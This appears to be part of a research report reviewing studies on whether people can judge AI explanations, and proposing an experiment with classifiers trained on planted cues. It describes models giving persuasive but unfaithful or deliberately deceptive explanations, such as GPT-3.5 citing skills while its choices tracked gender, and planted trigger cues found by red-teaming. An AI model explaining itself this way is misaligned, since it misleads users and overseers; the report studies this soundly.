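People usually read a model's reasoning to decide whether to accept its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether explanations help with this. The study had five groups of 25 high-school graduates, who would understand an explanation of a difficult science or maths problem but would usually be unable to solve it themselves. Each person saw eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each one was correct. They earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

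| Text shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference | Rated the text helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | – |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 64.0% |
| Later explanation in favour of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 83.0% |
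| Later explanation with arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 72.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning text accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw no text, but accepted right answers much more often. The difference between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, which shows how well they told the two apart, was as large as for people who saw the two-sided explanation. These figures don't really support the paper's conclusion that reasoning texts and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

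The researchers also write that explanations increased "false trust", which they define as

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted.

By this measure, the group without an explanation did worst, at 47.3%, while the other groups ranged from 40.9% to 43.9%. Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure to participants' limited knowledge, but that applied to every group. Participants who saw the two-sided explanation accepted wrong answers least often, at a rate 7 percentage points below the group with no text. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

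The last column is more relevant to faithfulness. People rated the one-sided explanations as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answers, even though a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote them after DeepSeek-R1 had already answered. They gave the lowest rating to the text that DeepSeek-R1 itself had produced on the way to its answer. People evidently did not rate a text by whether it came from the model that gave the answer, although coming from that model doesn't make the reasoning text faithful, as the results of Levy and colleagues show.

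People who rated the reasoning text as helpful also agreed with the model more often. They judged 86.7% of the answers to be right, compared with 35.6% among people who did not find the text helpful. The second group was more accurate, at 66.7% against 55.8%. Readers who feel that a text has revealed how the model works may only have found its argument persuasive.

### Finding a planted error

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted errors in reasoning texts and asked people to find them. GPT-5 solved each problem in six formats, and the researchers kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six. They then changed one step in some of the texts, introducing either a wrong calculation or a false premise, and treated the location of this error as the correct answer.

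In the part of the study about errors, each of the 50 participants saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without. A false alarm means someone reported an error in a text that had none.

| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Found the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
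| A plan followed by its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The most popular format, which included a plan, was one of the worst for finding errors, while participants found almost every error in the plain step-by-step text. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are a poor guide to which format helps them check an answer. This is probably right for finding errors, where the differences are large. The difference in false alarms, between 7.7% and 20.8%, is less certain because no format had more than 50 responses, so it may come down to about three answers. Participants also saw the same problem six times, so they could notice an error by comparing versions.

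The 95.5% success rate is much higher than the 29% that Levy and colleagues found, but the two tasks have little in common. A reader can catch a wrong calculation by doing the sum, whoever wrote it. Lim and colleagues had altered these steps, so a participant who found one had also found a sentence that was not part of GPT-5's reasoning. But participants recognised it because it was incorrect. If the researchers had replaced the step with a different but equally valid one, readers would have had no error to find, even though the text would have differed just as much from what GPT-5 wrote.

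People seem to check reasoning texts mainly against what they know about the subject. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants who looked for errors in long reasoning texts searched the web and relied on their own knowledge. Some examined the plan, others the main assumptions or results, and others passages where the model repeated itself. Searching the web works well for finding false statements, but it doesn't show which true statement influenced the answer.

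### Contradictions as a warning

The best evidence that readers can protect themselves comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). In its main experiment, 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a language model called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Like the study by Palod and colleagues, the experiment judged participants' answers against the correct ones.

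Without sources, an explanation increased agreement with Theta's right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with its wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but also population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and with 83.3% when it did not (p = 0.002).

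So people do notice some contradictions, and rely less on the answer when they do. Nineteen participants also wrote that they had rejected answers for this reason. But about seven in ten still accepted the wrong answer, only slightly below the 73% who accepted wrong answers that had no explanation. The contradictions seem to have cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation without making people much more suspicious than they would have been with no explanation. The researchers found the contradictions in three of the explanations rather than planting them, so those three questions may also have been easier than the others. For example, another contradiction depended on the fact that echidnas lay eggs, which some people would already know.

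Readers can spot a contradiction because both halves of it are in the text, but they can't judge from the text alone whether an explanation is faithful, because that depends on how the text relates to the model. The tower story about the lighthouse would be just as consistent if the classifier had never responded to the tower. An invented explanation could even sound more coherent than an honest one, because its writer can make all the details fit, while a model's real reasons might be untidy.

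A false explanation can be more convincing when it is logically consistent. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated whether statements were true, before and after an AI's feedback. Explanations that argued for the wrong verdict changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. People found these explanations less credible when the argument was logically invalid, but a valid argument from false premises lacked that cue. Because the experiment defined truth by whether each statement was correct, it also concerns wrong answers rather than a model's reasons.

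Sources can expose a wrong answer even when the explanation is consistent. In Kim and colleagues' study, when Theta gave a wrong answer with links, people who clicked on one were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. People who click may be more careful in general, but the links did tend to lead to accurate information. A page about Brazil's population can correct Theta's answer, but it doesn't explain why Theta gave it.

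Kim and colleagues say they use "explanation" to mean support for an answer, not an account of how a model reached it. Users don't always make this distinction. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Kim and colleagues report that many of them, especially those who knew little about language models, took its supporting details as a fairly faithful account of how it reached the answer. One participant in the main experiment complained that Theta's one-sentence answers "did not explain how Theta arrived at its conclusion".

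Theta was fictional. The researchers chose each of its answers in advance, right or wrong, and asked ChatGPT why it was correct, so all 24 explanations justified an answer that ChatGPT had not chosen. None of Theta's longer answers mentioned this. Only three of the explanations contained a contradiction, which was a clue that the answer was wrong, not that the reasons had come after it.

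## A study that could separate reasoning from story

None of the experiments so far asked people to tell a true explanation of a classifier's decision from an equally plausible false one. Testing this requires errors with a known cause, and the simplest way to get them is to create the cause. Researchers can train a classifier on photographs in which an irrelevant feature, called a cue, nearly always appears with one label. If the classifier comes to rely on the cue, it will make mistakes when the cue appears in other photographs. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) did this by adding a patch to training photographs of dogs. The more dog photographs had the patch, the more often the classifier mislabelled ships that had it too.

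### Earlier experiments with planted cues

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the breed each classifier predicted, and heat maps of the pixels that influenced the prediction. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. The median rating was 3 or 4 for a normal classifier, depending on the type of heat map, and 2 or 3 for one trained on a misleading cue. Participants rejected classifiers with other faults more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong.

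Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a similar study with 200 people and told one group about possible cues. People who saw no explanations gave a median rating of 4 to classifiers that relied on a cue, whether or not they knew about the cues. People who knew about the cues and saw how strongly the classifier responded to specific concepts gave a median rating of 2. Every other group that saw explanations gave a median of 3.

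But recommendations are an indirect measure. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* that people in their pilot studies approved a classifier even when they knew it was biased. The researchers therefore asked people directly which features were relevant to the classifier.

Their classifier distinguished between two animals made of blocks in computer-generated pictures. The animals differed in the position of their legs. The researchers also made colour and block shape correlate with the type of animal in the training pictures, but left background and posture unrelated to it. One group of participants saw 50 pictures sorted by the classifier's score. Another saw counterfactuals, in which a picture gradually changed until the classifier gave it a different label. A third saw groups of pictures with highlighted regions representing concepts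 the network had learned. The table shows how many of the 192 people in the analysis judged each feature correctly.

| Feature | Relevant to the classifier | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of legs | Yes | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape of blocks | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
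| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | – | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than the sorted pictures. They helped people notice the colour, but also led more people to call the background relevant, partly because it changed slightly in the counterfactual pictures. People who saw the concepts did worse than guessing on every feature.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 cues in one network. One was a smiley emoji that made the network label almost any photograph "bullfrog". People looked at images that tools had generated to reveal a cue, and picked the cue from eight options. With the best tool, they were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report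 that a new tool beat this result. Cues that changed the style of a whole image, such as a wood-grain texture, were still hard to find.

People can evidently find some planted causes when they have useful evidence about the model. But the participants never saw a written story with the wrong cause, so we don't know whether they would have rejected one.

### One mistake with two possible causes

The study design proposed here is original to this report but borrows from the experiments above. It uses two classifiers that make the same mistake for different reasons.

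Suppose researchers have photographs of lighthouses, missiles and other objects, and can paste in a streak of cloud beside the object or a red band around it. To train classifier A, they add the cloud to 95% of the missile photographs and few others, and add the band equally often to every kind of photograph. For classifier B, they swap the two cues. The link between cue and missiles has to be strong. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, varied the strength of such links and found that the stronger the link, the less accurate their network was when the cues later appeared at random.

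Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that a classifier learns it. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a classifier trained on recordings that paired dogs with clocks, which showed no sign of having learned the link. The researchers would therefore need to check each cue, and the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues provides a suitable score:

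score = P(f(x with cue) = "missile" | f(x) ≠ "missile").

The score is the share of photographs not already labeled "missile" that change to "missile" when the researchers add the cue. Adebayo and colleagues required a score above 0.85 for a classifier that relied on a cue, and below 0.1 for one that did not. Classifier A should score above 0.85 for the cloud and below 0.1 for the band, and classifier B should do the reverse. Heat maps can't replace this check, because they often highlighted a cue even when the classifier did not rely on it.

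A high average score doesn't establish the cause of any one mistake. The researchers should therefore make four versions of each test photograph and use only photographs that produce this pattern:

| Version of the lighthouse photograph | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and band | "missile" | "missile" |
| Cloud only | "missile" | "lighthouse" |
| Band only | "lighthouse" | "missile" |
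| Neither | "lighthouse" | "lighthouse" |

The researchers wouldn't need to blur anything, because they would still have the photographs without the added cues. Pasting can leave its own traces, though, so they should also paste in a piece of ordinary sky and confirm that the label stays the same. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a similar control, in which an image editor processes photographs with instructions not to remove anything.

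### Four stories about one photograph

Participants would see the version with both cues and the label "missile", and then read one of four stories. For classifier A, these are:

| Wording | True cause | False cause |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The classifier chose "missile" rather than "lighthouse" because of the streak of cloud beside the tower. | The classifier chose "missile" rather than "lighthouse" because of the red band painted around the tower. |
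| Counterfactual | The classifier would have chosen "lighthouse" rather than "missile" without the streak of cloud beside the tower. | The classifier would have chosen "lighthouse" rather than "missile" without the red band painted around the tower. |

The last story is a false counterfactual, because classifier A still chooses "missile" when the researchers remove the red band. A counterfactual is reliable when a researcher has found it by running the model, but anyone can write one without doing so.

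For classifier B, the stories about the band are true and those about the cloud are false. Each story is true for about half of its readers, so a difference in acceptance can't arise just because clouds make a better story than red bands. All four stories are 16 or 17 words long, have nearly the same grammar, and include both labels, so the counterfactual wording adds no extra facts.

These stories are drier than the CFstories because they leave out reasons such as a resemblance to a launch trail. A story that named the right cue but invented a resemblance would be neither clearly true nor clearly false. Once the basic experiment worked, researchers could add a resemblance to all four stories and see whether people accepted more of the false ones.

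### What participants would do

Classifiers A and B give this photograph the same label, so participants who saw only the photograph, the label and a story could not do better than chance at telling true stories from false ones. That result wouldn't reveal anything about people. Participants should therefore first see about 20 other photographs with the classifier's labels, some with the cloud and some with the band. A smaller group could skip these examples. If that group still did better than chance, the materials must contain some other clue to the answer.

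After the examples, participants would see the mislabelled lighthouse and write what they think caused the label and how sure they are. The question should ask for the cause, not a plausible story. Researchers could use these guesses to identify who had already worked out the answer and who accepted a story only because it matched a wrong guess. They can also use them to find faulty reasoning. In the study by Sixt and colleagues, for example, some people dismissed colour because both animals came in both colours, although each colour was more common in one of them.

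Participants would then read one story and say whether it gives the real reason for the label, with a bonus for a correct answer. They would say separately how convincing they found the story.

Finally, they would predict the classifier's labels for new lighthouse photographs with only the cloud or only the band. Someone who believes the cloud story should predict "missile" for photographs with the cloud and "lighthouse" for those with the band. Both predictions are right for classifier A and wrong for classifier B. People who believe a false story should therefore do worse than the 50% they would get by guessing, or by answering "lighthouse" every time. A group that reads no story would show how well people predict from the examples alone.

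Each participant would do this for four photographs, with a different pair of classifiers and different cues for each. The researchers would choose the story at random each time, so that participants could not work out the last answer by counting how many earlier stories were true.

### Scoring true and false stories separately

The main results would be the hit rate H, the share of true stories that participants accept, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of false stories they accept. The study would measure discrimination with d′ = z(H) − z(F), as for the electricity explanations.

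If participants accept 80% of true stories and 70% of false ones, d′ is 0.84 − 0.52, or about 0.32. In a study that used only true stories, 80% acceptance would look like a success. But with equal numbers of true and false stories, participants would be right only 55% of the time. More sceptical participants who accepted 50% of true stories and 37.5% of false ones would have the same d′.

Crossing truth with wording can show whether counterfactuals inform people or only persuade them. Suppose participants accept 80% of true plain stories and 70% of false ones, but 88% of true counterfactual stories and 80% of false ones. Then d′ for counterfactual stories is about 0.33, practically the same as for plain stories. The counterfactual wording would have made people more willing to believe any story, without helping them recognise the true ones.

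Sixt and colleagues' published results allow a rough calculation of this kind, if we count the answer "relevant" as acceptance. With the sorted pictures, people called relevant features relevant 79.4% of the time and irrelevant ones 16.9%, for a d′ of about 1.8. With counterfactuals, the rates were 90.9% and 25.0%, for a d′ of about 2.0. The counterfactuals may have improved discrimination slightly, but they also made people more willing to call a feature relevant. The study had only two irrelevant features, so this calculation is only an illustration.

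With four judgments per person, the researchers couldn't calculate d′ for each participant, because many would accept all or none of the true stories, and z is infinite at 0% and 100%. They would instead have to fit one statistical model to all the responses, with separate terms for participants and photographs.

### How many judgments the study needs

To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 60% correct answers from 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs

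n = [(1.96·√(0.5·0.5) + 0.84·√(0.6·0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

independent judgments. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5 if participants accept 60% of true stories and 40% of false ones. Smaller effects need much larger samples. For the example with 80% and 70% acceptance, comparing the two rates directly would take about 590 judgments.

Comparing the two wordings also takes more judgments than testing one of them against chance. If people were right 60% of the time with counterfactual stories and 50% with plain ones, the study would need about 388 judgments for each wording, or 776 in total.

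Because each person makes four judgments, the design effect described earlier raises the number of judgments required. If differences between people account for 5% of the variation in whether answers are correct, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.05 = 1.15, from 194 to about 224, which requires 56 people.

Having few photographs is a more serious limitation, as it was in the CFstories survey. Suppose that accuracy varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is a guess but close to the variation in the CFstories scores after allowing for chance. Even with unlimited participants, an average of 60% across six photographs would have a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 71%. With 30 photographs, the interval would be about 56% to 64%. The photographs should also come from many separately trained classifiers, since a single training run could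 otherwise explain an unusual result.

### What would remain out of reach

A planted cue is simpler than many natural causes, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that not all real faults are likely to resemble planted ones. A classifier may label a lighthouse "missile" because of many faint features that have no everyday names, and then no one-sentence explanation would be true. People who correctly identify the red bands as a cause might therefore still fail to recognise the causes of ordinary errors. Failure would be more informative, because people who can't identify such a simple cause would probably do no better with a complicated one.

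Researchers could move towards natural causes by looking for cues that a model has learned on its own. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a screening test for text classifiers that uses examples containing a cue but whose correct label differs from the one associated with it. A classifier that relies on the cue will still choose the associated label unusually often.

Language models also produce false stories themselves, so researchers don't have to write them. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and when the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender. Researchers could test whether people can tell such an explanation from one that mentions gender,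 though age or skills might also have influenced the choice.

Several causes can also act together. In Casper and colleagues' network, a strawberry led to the label "goose" only in photographs of red wolves, so both "without the strawberry" and "without the wolf" would be true counterfactuals. The proposed design excludes such photographs, and those in which either of two features alone would produce the label, so it can't show how people deal with them.

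Even when features are separate, the line between true and false causes can be unclear. In the study by Sixt and colleagues, changing the shape of the blocks altered 3.9% of the classifier's labels and changing the background altered 2.6%, but the researchers counted only block shape as relevant. They had a good reason, because changes in shape moved the classifier's score in a fairly consistent direction and changes in background did not. Still, a participant who called the background relevant would have been partly right.

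After one or two photographs, participants may also learn to look for a pasted-in feature. Using new cues for each photograph would help, as would analyzing each person's first judgment separately. But asking participants whether a story gives the real reason already suggests that it might not. People seldom get that warning when they read explanations in everyday use, so they may accept false stories more readily than participants would.
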